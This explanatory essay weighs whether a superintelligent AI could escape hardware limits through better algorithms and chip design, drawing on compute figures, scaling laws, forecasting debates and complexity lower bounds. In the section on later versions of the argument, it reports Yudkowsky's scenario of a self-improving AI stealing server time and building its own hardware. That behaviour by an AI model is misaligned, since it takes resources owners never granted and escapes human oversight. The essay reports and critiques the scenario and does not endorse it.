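# Could a superintelligent system overcome hardware limits through better design?

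## Computation, its costs and its measures

Forecasters disagree about whether a superintelligent AI system could overcome a shortage of hardware through better design. Such a system, which nobody has yet built, would be far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work, including research. Some forecasters expect it to find much more efficient algorithms and then design better chips. Critics reply that computation has mathematical, physical and economic requirements that ingenuity cannot remove. People on both sides often confuse the claim that a fixed stock of chips could do much more than it does today with the claim that hardware would no longer be a limit. A hundredfold gain in efficiency would greatly increase what one data centre could do, but the owner of two data centres would still have roughly twice the capacity of the owner of one.

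*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google DeepMind, sets a higher bar for superintelligence. The system must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work for ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. A machine that outperformed every individual chemist but not the whole profession would fall short. The report also allows that a single superintelligence may consist of millions of instances working in parallel. Hardware then matters however clever the system is, because it determines how many instances can run at once and how fast.

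### Operations and hardware

An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure for a task, and two algorithms for the same task can need very different amounts of work. To find a name in an alphabetical list of a million, a program can read from the top, which takes half a million comparisons on average. It can instead check the middle name, discard the half of the list that cannot contain the target, and repeat, which takes about twenty comparisons on the same computer. People who expect to do more with existing chips are relying largely on improvements of this kind, though most are far smaller.

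The usual unit of work in AI is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, which republishes estimates from Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks AI's use of computation, counts a multiplication followed by an addition as two FLOP. It counts an operation on 8-bit numbers the same as one on more precise 32-bit numbers, although the 8-bit operation uses far fewer resources. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, estimates that training a recent leading model takes about 10^26 FLOP. If everyone on Earth did one operation a second, that would take about 400 million years. A chatbot's reply takes roughly 10^14 FLOP, so one training run takes as much arithmetic as a trillion replies.

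A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. Nvidia's H100 can in principle perform 1,979 trillion operations a second (1,979 teraFLOP per second) on 8-bit numbers, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) uses that figure to express the capacity of other chips in "H100-equivalents". Real programs fall short of this peak, and the share of it they achieve is called utilisation. *Nvidia разогнала обучение ИИ-моделей до 13 эксафлопс на 12 288 ускорителях*, published by the Russian technology site ixbt.com in November 2026, describes a training test in which 12,288 of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips sustained 13 × 10^18 FLOP per second, or 1,060 teraFLOP per second each. At that rate, they would take about three months to perform 10^26 FLOP. Each chip ran at 1,258 teraFLOP per second on sequences of 8,000 tokens (words or fragments of words), but at only 883 on sequences of a million.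 Chips that train a model together must also keep sending each other parameters and intermediate results. Nvidia scheduled those transfers separately for each matrix multiplication, so that most of them happened while the chips were calculating.

Arithmetic speed is therefore only one of the limits on hardware. Memory has to hold a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, along with the working data. Nvidia's test model had two trillion parameters, far too many for a single chip. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which numbers travel between memory and the arithmetic units, is also limited. When a language model writes text, the chip has to read parameters and stored context for each new token and does relatively little arithmetic per number read, so the arithmetic units often sit idle. The H800, a variant of the H100, has the same peak speed but slower memory and slower links to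 other chips, so Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assumed a lower utilisation for it.

The gap between arithmetic and memory is visible in the world's total stock of AI chips. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (ixbt.com, 2026) reports the institute's estimates that between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, peak 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold, while the capacity to serve AI agents grew 4.6-fold. The assumed workload has 262,000 tokens of stored context and about 1,000 new tokens per request, so serving capacity depends heavily on memory. That capacity is a calculated potential, and in a test with an actual model, Kimi K3, the GB300 delivered about half the predicted throughput.

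Computation can also be measured in energy, money and the number of chips, and a single training run shows how to convert between them. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, took 246 million H100-hours to train, equivalent to running 100,000 H100 chips for a little over 100 days. Each chip draws up to 700 watts. Epoch AI multiplies this by 2.03 to include other computing equipment, by 1.2 for cooling and power conversion, and by about three-quarters because average draw is below the peak, which gives a total of 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity. At rental prices of about $2 per chip-hour, the run would cost $490 million. The inputs rest largely on vague company statements, so these estimates are not very reliable beyond the first digit.

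To get from operations to money directly, Denain and Wu use a formula:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

A training run of 10^26 FLOP on H800 chips, which have a peak of 989 teraFLOP per second at 16-bit precision, needs about 80 million chip-hours at 35% utilisation. At $2 per chip-hour, that costs about $160 million. At 15% utilisation, the same run needs about 187 million chip-hours and costs about $375 million. Both percentages lie within the range that Denain and Wu assume for the main phase of training. The number of operations is the same in both cases, so a developer can save money by keeping chips busier as well as by finding an algorithm that needs less arithmetic.

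### Training, inference and experiments

Compute means computation available or used, and its several uses compete for the same chips. Training compute is used to create a model, and Grok 4 required about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Inference compute is used to run a model after training. OpenAI, with around a billion users to serve, split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between inference and research and development, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

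Experiment compute is the computation developers use to test research ideas. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and that 9.6% of it went to the final training runs of released models. The rest went to trial runs at various scales, the generation of artificial training data, basic research and other development work. The final runs' share was 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they went public in January 2026. Measured in operations rather than money, these shares are probably somewhat higher, because experiments tend to leave chips idle more often, through failed jobs and waiting between runs.

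Published training figures leave out much of the computation behind a model. An AI system that tries to improve AI on a fixed stock of chips must also divide those chips between running itself and testing its ideas.

### Scaling laws

Developers buy compute on this scale because its effect on a model is fairly predictable. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to past training runs, that relates a model's error to the compute spent on training it. The error is usually the loss, a score for how badly the model predicts the next token of a text. A common form is

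L(C) = L∞ + A × C^(−α)

where C is the training compute, A and α are constants that researchers fit to the data, and L∞ is the irreducible loss, the part that remains however much compute goes in. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, took the irreducible part to be 1.9 in their experiments and fitted a power law to what was left.

Error falls predictably, but ever more slowly, as compute grows. If α is 0.05, a round number for illustration, and the reducible part of the loss starts at 1.00, ten times the compute brings it to 0.89, a hundred times to 0.79, and a thousand times to 0.71. Each step takes ten times as much compute as the one before and reduces the loss by a little less. Halving the reducible loss would take about a million times the compute.

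The law also depends on how a developer divides compute between a larger model and more training data. Kaplan and colleagues proposed an influential split in 2020 that put too little into data. Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion, a rule that researchers call Chinchilla scaling. This correction lowered the compute needed for a given loss without new chips or a new kind of network, so it counts as an algorithmic improvement.

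How much a lower loss improves ability is much less certain. Genewein and colleagues describe scaling laws as highly predictive over a limited range, and point to cases where simple ones break down. They argue that progress will be slow if steady gains in capability require exponentially growing compute, but exponential if capability grows in proportion to compute. They do not claim to know which holds. Depending on the answer, the same hundredfold saving in compute could mean a modestly better system or a radically better one.

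### Compute-equivalent gain and effective compute

The compute-equivalent gain of a better method is the factor by which it cuts the compute needed to reach the same performance. Gundlach and colleagues define it as a function f(C), where the new method with C/f(C) of compute matches the old method with C. If the old method needs 10^27 FLOP to reach some level of performance and the new one needs 10^26, the gain at C = 10^27 FLOP is 10.

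Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by this gain. A run of 10^26 FLOP with a method ten times as efficient as the reference counts as 10^27 FLOP of effective compute, because the reference method would have needed 10^27 FLOP to produce an equally good model. Genewein and colleagues describe better algorithms as making a given fleet of chips comparable to a larger fleet without them. They multiply the gains from cheaper hardware, rising investment and better algorithms to estimate that effective compute grows roughly tenfold a year.

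This arithmetic can mislead because a method's compute-equivalent gain can change with the amount of compute used. Gundlach and colleagues trained small language models of two designs: the transformer, which today's large models use, and the long short-term memory network (LSTM), an older design that processes text one token after another. To reach a loss of 3.4 on their adjusted scale, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer. To reach a more demanding loss of 2.5, it needed 29 times as much. The transformer is therefore a scale-dependent improvement, and its gain over the LSTM grows with compute. When the same researchers compared a modern transformer with an early one, the compute saving stayed about the same at every size they tested.

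The choice of reference method can affect measured progress just as much. If a developer adopts the transformer and then changes only the size of its training runs for five years, each year's model shows a larger gain over the LSTM than the last, and algorithmic progress seems rapid. Yet the gain over the first transformer is a factor of 1 every year, meaning no improvement, because the algorithm hasn't changed. Gundlach and colleagues point out that progress can look exponential relative to one baseline and be zero relative to another. A forecast that AI will become a thousand times more efficient is therefore incomplete without the starting method and the level of performance held constant. Because an improvement like the transformer yields a larger gain in larger training runs, a system short of chips would get only the smaller gain.

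### The present scale

According to Epoch AI's summary of its findings, Grok 4 still has the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) already listed Grok 4 as the largest model in September 2025, and noted that developers often keep the exact training compute of their leading models secret. The compute used to train frontier models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so a later model has probably passed Grok 4 without a published estimate. Even the estimates that Epoch AI rates as "confident" may be off by a factor of three in either direction.

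The largest AI data centre by power is the site Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, with about 1,037 megawatts for its computing equipment as of November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). The city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. The New Carlisle figure is the site's capacity, so it may draw less at a given moment, and about four in five such estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* put the site's computing capacity at 818,000 H100-equivalents and its capital cost at $39.3 billion in October 2026. If the whole site worked on one job at 30% of its peak rate, it could repeat the training of Grok 4 in about twelve days.

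*The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, by Satariano, Mozur and colleagues, uses Epoch AI's figures to report that data centres worldwide hold about 20 million AI chips, a number that should double roughly every nine months. At the end of 2025, OpenAI alone could use some 1.7 million H100-equivalents, which Epoch AI estimates at about 10% to 15% of the world's supply. OpenAI's electrical capacity had roughly tripled in a year, from 0.6 to 1.9 gigawatts, while its computing capacity had more than quadrupled, because newer chips perform more operations per unit of energy. Physical limits must eventually end that improvement in efficiency.

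## The argument that a superintelligence would overcome its hardware limits

The argument began with I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computers. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far outdoes the cleverest person at every kind of intellectual work. Designing machines is intellectual work, so such a machine could design a better one, which could then design an even better one. Good called this an "intelligence explosion".

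Good did not expect an intelligence explosion to happen on a fixed stock of hardware. He wrote that a machine that refused to design its own successor could still improve itself "by acquiring new equipment". He priced artificial neurons at ten dollars each and thought that a hundred billion dollars might pay for all the neurons in a human being. He expected computers to send pulses about a million times faster than neurons do, but thought the machine would probably still need vast numbers of components working at once, like the brain. He also recognized that the brain might be a poor guide because neurons are unreliable, so it may perform many more operations than a machine with reliable parts would need. Three years earlier, Good (1962) had guessed that the machine would arrive in 1978 and would be expensive because the human cortex has about ten billion neurons.

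In the 1965 paper, Good answered a critic who had said on television that nobody would bother to build a machine with human intelligence, because people are cheaper to make in the usual way. Good replied that if such a machine were possible, one that cost twice as much would probably be ultraintelligent. He gave no derivation for the factor of two. If that figure is right, hardware hardly matters once a machine reaches human level, but if an ultraintelligent machine would cost a thousand times as much, whether anyone builds one could depend on hardware.

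### Later versions of the argument

The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated how quickly an AI could improve itself, first in a long series of blog posts in late 2008 and again in person in 2011. Yudkowsky later described the dispute from his side in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). Hanson imagined an economy of software copies of scanned human brains. Whoever bought a computer could run another worker on it almost at once, and the economy might double every month or so. That growth would always depend on hardware, because every extra worker would need a computer.

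Yudkowsky thought copying ordinary minds was the worst use of the computing power, because the same chips could run faster, larger or, best of all, better-designed minds. He pointed out that no number of chimpanzees can replace a human researcher. Hanson distrusted this kind of reasoning because nobody had measured the quantities in it. He preferred to extrapolate from past changes in growth, such as those that came with farming and industry. After reading a draft of the 2013 paper, he replied that he had left better minds out of his formal model but did not think their effect was negligible. Both men expected more hardware to help, but they differed over how much ability a given amount could yield. Past growth rates can't settle that question for a kind of mind that has never existed.

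The 2013 paper recasts Good's idea as a question about returns, or how much more ability a system gains by using its existing ability to improve itself. Yudkowsky compares this with a nuclear pile, in which each splitting atom releases neutrons that can split others. The reaction grows if each fission causes more than one further fission on average, and dies out if it causes fewer than one.

An AI's self-improvement would slow almost to a stop if each equal step in performance took exponentially more computing. An effort of w would then yield an improvement of log(w), and reinvesting that improvement would yield log(w + log(w)). With natural logarithms, an effort of a million units yields 13.8 units, and adding those 13.8 to the effort raises the yield by about one part in a million. At the other extreme, each round of improvement makes a larger one possible. In Yudkowsky's version of that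 case, the AI first rewrites its own software and buys or steals time on other people's servers, neither of which requires new chip factories. By the time those gains run out, it can design proteins that assemble molecular machinery, which it uses to build much faster processors.

Yudkowsky left hardware until last because new chips take so long to arrive. He noted that an investment that returns a hundredfold after a year is far worse than one that returns 1.001-fold after an hour, if the owner can keep reinvesting. Compounded hourly for a year, the second returns about 6,300-fold. The comparison assumes that the AI can find a 0.1% improvement every hour for 8,760 hours. Yudkowsky wrote that changes to the code "will hit a ceiling" at some point, but he expected the AI to be capable enough by then to get what it needed from the physical world.

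Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, gave the argument two of its standard terms, recalcitrance and hardware overhang, in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Recalcitrance is a system's resistance to improvement. The rate of improvement equals the skilled effort applied divided by recalcitrance. A hardware overhang exists if the world already has far more computing power than the right software needs when someone writes it. The new system could then run in many copies, or very fast, without waiting for new chips. Developers today keep their chips busy, so an overhang would now have to come mostly from a sudden gain in efficiency rather than from idle machines.

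Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a more recent version of this argument in the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *But won't we run out of data*, they treat shortages of data and electricity as delays that last until somebody invents a better method. They argue that better methods must exist because a human runs on about 100 watts and learns from far less data than an AI model. They add that leading AI hardware has become 40% more energy-efficient each year, and that by one estimate the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. They concede that AI techniques might stop improving before they reach superintelligence.

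### The four premises

These authors don't set the argument out in the same way, but the strong version of it needs four premises:

1. Today's AI systems use their hardware far below what is possible.
2. A system can find better designs mainly by thinking, with little extra hardware.
3. A more capable system finds better designs faster than they become harder to find.
4. Where software gains end, the system can design better hardware and have it made in time.

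The evidence for unused potential in today's hardware comes largely from humans, who show that general intelligence can run on little power. They don't show that today's silicon chips could match them, because the brain is a different sort of machine. *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, an Effective Altruism Forum post by a writer with a doctorate in computational neuroscience, suggests another reason for caution. Evolution may have done much of the brain's training in advance, in which case a human childhood is only the last and least demanding part of the process. Yudkowsky adds that human minds are badly designed, since most people can't multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads. That is a good reason to expect minds better than ours, but it doesn't show how much computation they would need.

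His best example of discovery by thought is computer chess. He says a modern chess program on a ten-year-old computer beats a ten-year-old program on a modern computer, although hobbyists put far less effort into the programs than Intel put into its chips. Ideas can therefore be worth more than hardware. But AI developers seldom find their ideas by thought alone, which is why experiments use so much of their compute. Genewein and colleagues expect that even AI researchers working at superhuman speed would have to run larger and larger experiments and wait for the results. They also think more capable systems may need fewer experiments, because such systems would start from better hypotheses. The main uncertainty in this premise is how far better hypotheses could replace experiments.

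Yudkowsky quotes the philosopher David Chalmers's simple version of the premise about acceleration, that a given increase in intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems that it can design. As evidence, Yudkowsky argues that the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step before it, so intelligence did not become drastically harder to improve. He calls this summary "incredibly oversimplified". It also fits the case of a fixed stock of chips badly, because evolution was adding hardware too, and a human brain has about four times the volume of a chimpanzee's. Yudkowsky replies that most of the difference between the two species probably lies in how their brains work. That may well be true, but the evolutionary record doesn't show how far better wiring alone would have raised intelligence in a brain that stayed small.

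The argument starts from Moore's law, the trend in which human engineers doubled the power of chips every eighteen months or so. If the engineers were programs running on the chips they designed, each doubling would also double their speed. After the first eighteen months, the next doubling would take nine months and the one after that four and a half, so any number of doublings would fit within 36 months. Yudkowsky doesn't believe this figure, because physical limits would intervene, and he thinks better algorithms would matter more in practice. He concludes only that chip design should speed up when the designers do. A mind that ran a million times as fast as ours would do a year of thinking in 31 seconds, and he asks whether it would still need eighteen months to produce the next generation of computers.

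It might need a good part of that time if building and testing take up most of those months. Genewein and colleagues make this point about chip manufacture, which faster thinking can speed up only so far. The premise therefore depends heavily on the words "in time". A five-year wait for a new factory would matter a great deal to a system whose software gains had run out while its rivals were buying chips, though not to one under no time pressure.

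Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI could bypass factories by designing proteins now has a little evidence against it. Genewein and colleagues consider AlphaFold superhuman in the single domain of predicting protein structures, but it has not led to molecular factories. Yudkowsky had a general AI in mind, which would do much more with such predictions than AlphaFold can. Still, predicting a protein's shape has turned out to be far from building a computer with it.

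### The three conclusions

People use these premises to support conclusions of very different strength. The weakest is that a given ability will need less compute in future than it does now. This requires only that some inefficiency remains and that somebody removes it. A human team could do that by running experiments on a large number of chips, and the conclusion would still hold if progress slowed every year. It doesn't depend on an AI that improves itself or designs hardware, and critics of the larger argument can accept it.

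A bolder conclusion is that today's chips could run a system far above human level. As a claim about what is possible, it needs only the premise that the chips have unused potential, but in a much stronger form. The chips must be able to support abilities that no system has yet, as well as run existing abilities with less computation. Nobody has measured how much computation those new abilities would need. The claim also depends on whether "today's chips" means the world's whole stock or the chips in one data centre.

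The argument becomes a forecast only with further premises. If no new chips are available, the search for a better design and the training of the new system must both run on existing ones, so discovery must be possible with little extra hardware. Anyone who expects the AI to do this itself within months must also assume that improvement will outpace the growing difficulty of research. The argument does not depend on better chips, so showing that factories are slow to build does not refute it.

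The strongest conclusion, that hardware would set no practical limit, requires all four premises and one more assumption. Under the three software premises, each chip does more useful work, but more chips would still do more. Under the hardware premise, better chips come later, but a system that designs and makes them is presumably short of computing power. The conclusion therefore also requires that the system and its owners can get enough computing power for everything they want. Better design doesn't guarantee this, because it also depends on their goals and on competition.

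A common definition of intelligence makes this easier to see. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) define intelligence as optimisation power, roughly the ability to bring about what one wants, divided by the resources used. Rearranged, that gives

optimisation power = intelligence × resources

By this definition, a more intelligent system gets more out of each chip, but resources remain a factor in the formula however intelligent the system becomes. A system a thousand times as intelligent could match a rival with a thousand times its hardware, but would fall behind if the rival adopted the same design. The formula is too simple for real tasks, many of which don't divide neatly among more machines. But it does distinguish using hardware better, which increases the intelligence factor, from not being limited by hardware, which would require resources to stop mattering.

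### Why "smart enough to solve any problem" is not an argument

One version of the argument reaches the strongest conclusion without the premises. *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* has an imagined opponent say that humans may be reaching the limits of computing, "but AI will be smarter than us and AI will figure it out". On this view, a shortage of hardware is just another problem that a superintelligence would solve.

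The argument is mistaken because being better at finding the best possible design does not make that design any better. Suppose the most efficient program possible for some task would do fifty times as much per chip as today's. Human researchers might achieve a fivefold gain in ten years, while a superintelligence might achieve the full fiftyfold gain in an afternoon. Neither could exceed that, because the task and the machine set the limit. Similarly, searching an alphabetical list by repeatedly halving it takes the same number of comparisons however clever the method's inventor was and however quickly they found it.

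A defender can fairly answer that nobody knows where most of these limits are, and that people have often mistaken their own failures for limits of nature. A clever designer can also replace the problem with an easier one. Perfect play at chess would require an exhaustive search too large for even very advanced computers, and Genewein and colleagues accept that no superintelligence will manage provably perfect play. They argue that this hardly matters, because approximate methods play extremely well with a tiny fraction of the computation. Proof that an exact answer takes too much computation may therefore do little to limit a system that only needs a good one.

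But whether a good approximation exists that needs little computation again depends on the problem itself. Genewein and colleagues suspect that for many problems of interest, the only way to learn how good the approximations are is to find and run them. So someone who expects a superintelligence to get round a particular limit needs a reason to think a way round it exists.

The forum post contains the reverse mistake. Its author correctly argues that a single constraint is enough to end exponential growth, but then concludes that AI will level off at about the ability of a very intelligent person who remembers all human knowledge. The existence of a limit doesn't show that the limit is at that level. One commenter accepts that progress will flatten out but expects this to happen far above human level.

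The author's evidence about algorithms is also thin. The author notes that the largest gains in sorting came early, between BubbleSort in 1956 and QuickSort in 1959, and doubts that forty years of work on neural networks could have missed any huge improvement. Yet the transformer, which needs far less compute than the LSTM for the same performance, only appeared in 2017. In the comments on the post, the author calls the argument about algorithms the weakest of the set.

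### Why greater efficiency need not end the demand for chips

If software became a hundred times as efficient, the world could make do with a hundredth of the chips only if people wanted the same amount of work done as before. Suppose a company pays $2 for an hour on a chip and earns $3 from the work. A method ten times as efficient lets the same hour produce ten times as much. Even if the price of that work falls by half, the hour now earns $15, so the company has a much stronger reason to rent another chip. An hour on the chip would earn less than it did at the start only if the price of the work fell below a tenth of its original level.

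The number of chips needed depends on whether demand for computing work grows faster than efficiency. If efficiency rises tenfold, people need twice as many chips to do twenty times as much work, but only half as many to do five times as much.

Genewein and colleagues estimate that better hardware and algorithms together cut the cost of running a fixed AI workload at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a job that costs a billion dollars today would cost about a quarter of a million in six years and just under a thousand dollars in ten. They argue that demand for compute could grow anyway, because more advanced systems may need much more of it and developers may spend the savings on research or on simulations that generate training data. Cheaper AI also encourages cyber attackers to use more of it, which forces defenders to do the same. If rivals are competing for scarce chips, the shortage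 would continue even if they all became more efficient.

Yudkowsky expected a self-improving AI to seek more hardware too. He wrote that extra hardware increases the return on better algorithms, since a system gains more from an improvement it can run on more machines. A better algorithm also makes each new chip more useful. In his scenario, the AI looks for more server time while it rewrites its own code.

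The same paper describes a world in which demand for new chips does collapse, because self-improvement dies out and faster chips accomplish little more than slower ones. In that world, Intel has no reason to build another factory, and no superintelligence ever appears.

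## What mathematics proves about the least work a problem needs

For a few problems, mathematicians have proved a lower bound, which is a minimum amount of work that every method must do, including methods nobody has thought of yet.

### Sorting a million names

Suppose a program must sort a million names and can learn their order only by comparing two at a time. The obvious method compares every name with every other, which takes about 500 billion comparisons. Merge sort builds short sorted lists and repeatedly merges them in pairs, which takes at most about 19 million comparisons.

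A counting argument shows that no method can do much better. Three names can stand in six possible orders. Each comparison has two outcomes, so two comparisons can have at most four combinations of outcomes, too few to tell six orders apart. Any method will therefore sometimes need a third comparison. In general, n names have n! possible orders, where n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n, and k comparisons can distinguish at most 2^k of them. So a method that always works needs

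k ≥ log2(n!)

comparisons. For a million names, that comes to about 18.5 million. Ingenuity saves a factor of roughly 27,000 over the obvious method and then stops. Merge sort is already within 3% of the bound.

The bound applies only to methods that compare items. To sort a million people by age in years, a program can go through the list once, tally each age, and write out the ages in order from the tallies. It never compares two people, and it needs only a few million simple steps. It still has to read every age, which takes at least a million steps, but it avoids the factor of 18.5. Many apparent limits on computation are similarly narrow, because their proofs assume a particular set of operations or form of input.

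### Problems that no program can speed up

Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved the time hierarchy theorem in 1965. It implies, for example, that some problems with inputs of size n can be solved in about n^3 steps, but no program can solve them in n^2 steps.

The proof constructs such a problem using a program D. D takes the text of any other program, runs that program on its own text for a limited number of steps, and then gives the opposite answer. Suppose a faster program F always gave the same answers as D and finished within the limit. Given the text of F, D would run F on that text and give the opposite answer, so the two programs would disagree. F therefore can't exist. D needs only slightly more time than the limit, because running another program step by step adds a modest overhead.

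D's answers have no other use, and the theorem doesn't show which useful problems are hard. But mathematicians have used it to prove that a few recognisable problems are. In 1981, Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that the number of steps needed to compute perfect play in a form of chess generalised to boards of any size grows exponentially with the size of the board.

Most problems of practical interest have no such proof. In the travelling salesman problem, a program must find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. If someone proposes a trip of under 1,000 kilometres, anyone can check it by adding up the distances. But every known method guaranteed to find such a trip if one exists can take a number of steps that grows exponentially with the number of cities. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers are easy to check in this way, and P is the class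 of those that are also easy to solve. "Easy" here means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The travelling salesman problem is one of thousands of NP-hard problems, which means that a fast method for any one of them would provide a fast method for everything in NP.

No one has proved whether P equals NP. Most computer scientists expect that it doesn't, because decades of attempts to find a fast method for any NP-hard problem have failed. If they are right, no such method exists, but without a proof, it remains possible that a superintelligence could find one.

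### The limit on quantum search

Quantum computers might escape these limits because they can work on a combination of many possible inputs at once. Mathematicians know how much this helps with the simplest kind of search, in which exactly one of N possible inputs is correct and the only way to recognise it is to test it. An ordinary computer needs N/2 tests on average. Lov Grover found a quantum algorithm that needs about (π/4)√N, so for a trillion possibilities it needs about 785,000 tests instead of 500 billion.

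The gain is a square root because each possible input has an amplitude, and the chance of observing that input is the square of its amplitude. All amplitudes start at 1/√N, and each test can add only about 2/√N to the correct input's amplitude. After k tests, the chance of success is therefore about 4k²/N while k is small, compared with k/N on an ordinary computer. Bennett, Bernstein and colleagues (1996) proved in *Strengths and Weaknesses of Quantum Computing* that any quantum algorithm needs at least a number of tests proportional to √N. Zalka later showed in *Grover's quantum searching algorithm is optimal* that no method gives a higher chance of success than Grover's for the same number of tests.

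Extra hardware also helps a quantum search less than an ordinary one. If a hundred ordinary computers divide the possibilities among them, they finish a hundred times sooner than one would. Zalka proved that a hundred quantum computers finish only ten times sooner, however they work together.

These proofs assume that the program can't look inside the test to see how it works. Peter Shor's quantum algorithm for finding the factors of large numbers exploits the structure of its problem, and it is exponentially faster than any known method for ordinary computers. Bennett and colleagues therefore stress that their result doesn't rule out fast quantum methods for NP-hard problems. Such a method would have to use the problem's structure, since quantum mechanics alone gives only a square-root speedup.

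### The cost of attention

One family of lower bounds concerns the transformer. In attention, a transformer scores each token against every other token, turns the scores into weights and takes a weighted average of the tokens' information. A text of n tokens has n² pairs, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the work. A million tokens make a trillion pairs, and a large model repeats this work in many parallel units, called heads, in each of its many layers.

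Alman and Song (2023), in *Fast Attention Requires Bounded Entries*, asked whether a program could find the averages without working through all the pairs. They found that the answer depends on the size of the numbers that represent the tokens. If each token is represented by about log n numbers, all well below √(log n), an algorithm can get extremely close to the exact result in little more than n steps. Once the numbers reach about √(log n), no algorithm can guarantee that accuracy in "truly subquadratic" time, meaning a number of steps that grows as n to some fixed power below 2, such as n^1.99.

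This second half of the result depends on the strong exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture about finding true-or-false values for n variables that satisfy a list of conditions. Trying every combination takes about 2^n steps, and the conjecture is that no method is substantially faster on all such problems. If P equals NP, the conjecture is false and this argument for the bound on attention fails.

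Alman and Song had ruled out only very accurate shortcuts. Haverbeck, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) extended this to rough ones in *Efficiently Approximating Attention Is Hard*. If the values that attention averages lie between 0 and 1, a program that ignores the text and always outputs one half is off by at most one half. They proved, under the same conjecture, that no truly subquadratic algorithm can guarantee a smaller error for every input.

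Their proof uses attention to solve a different problem, in which a program receives two sets of binary strings and must find a pair, one from each set, that is nearly as alike as possible. Other researchers had already shown that this takes close to n² steps if the conjecture is true. Haverbeck and colleagues encode the strings as tokens, so that similar strings receive high scores, and add dummy tokens whose scores fall between those of similar and dissimilar strings. The output is then close to 1 if a sufficiently similar pair exists and close to 0 if not, so even a crude approximation is enough to distinguish the two cases. Repeating the test with different thresholds finds the pair. A fast way to approximate attention would therefore also solve the string problem quickly, which would contradict the conjecture.

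Haverbeck and colleagues show that a model writing text would still need close to n steps for each new token in the worst case, even if it first organised everything it had stored about the earlier tokens. This holds even if the new token gives most of its attention to a single earlier one, because no fast method can always find which one. A model also can't save much by computing its heads together. *On the Computational Hardness of Transformers* (Saha, Ye and colleagues, 2026) proves under the same conjecture that a transformer with L layers of H heads needs about L × H × n² steps, the same as computing every head separately.

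These are strong results about attention, but they leave much room to improve AI. They limit how fast the work grows as the input gets longer, so a program that did a thousandth of the usual n² work at every length would be consistent with all of them. They also concern the worst inputs, and real text may be much easier. In *Support Basis*, Aliakbarpour, Braverman and colleagues report that the numbers in real models are rarely as small as Alman and Song's fast algorithm requires, but they also offer an efficient method without that requirement. Haverbeck and colleagues count this method among those that exploit properties of the actual data, which the lower bound allows.

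A developer could also replace attention with an operation that needs less computation. Saha and colleagues object that the existing replacements lose accuracy as models grow. This is a serious practical objection, but it applies only to the replacements people have tried so far.

### How unevenly algorithms have improved

Lower bounds exist for too few problems to show how much room for improvement is typical, so the record of past improvement is also useful. In 2010, science advisers to President Obama wrote that in many areas better algorithms had improved performance far more than faster processors had, but their evidence came from a single kind of program. Sherry and Thompson (2021) collected a much wider sample for *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, drawing 113 families of algorithms from 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers. Each family solves one problem, such as sorting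 by comparison. They counted a new algorithm as an improvement only if it made the worst-case work grow more slowly with the size of the problem.

Just under half of the families had improved little or not at all. At the other extreme, 14% had improved by more than 1,000% a year on average, typically because someone had replaced a method that took exponential time with one that didn't. The comparison with hardware, for which Sherry and Thompson used processor speeds from 1978 to 2017, depends heavily on the size of the problem:

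| Items in the problem | Median improvement per year | Families that improved faster than hardware |
|---|---|---|
| One thousand | 6% | 18% |
| One million | 15% | 30% |
| One billion | 28% | 43% |

The median algorithm family improved faster than hardware only for problems with about a trillion items. In most families at the sizes in the table, hardware improved faster than algorithms.

One of the most dramatic speedups came in finding the run of consecutive numbers with the largest sum in a list of n numbers. Ulf Grenander posed the problem in 1977 with a method that took n^3 steps, and by 1982 others had reduced this to n. For a list of a million numbers, that is a trillionfold gain. The Computing Community Consortium (2024), a US body that promotes computing research, compares it with a gain of about 30,000-fold from hardware over 30 years. The growth rate can't improve further because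 any method has to read all n numbers, so extrapolating from the gains between 1977 and 1982 would have badly overestimated later progress.

The pace of improvement has also slowed. In the 1970s, researchers improved 34% of the algorithm families then known, but that share fell in later decades. Sherry and Thompson don't know why. Some algorithms may already be the best possible, the easier discoveries may already have been made, or researchers may have turned to approximate methods.

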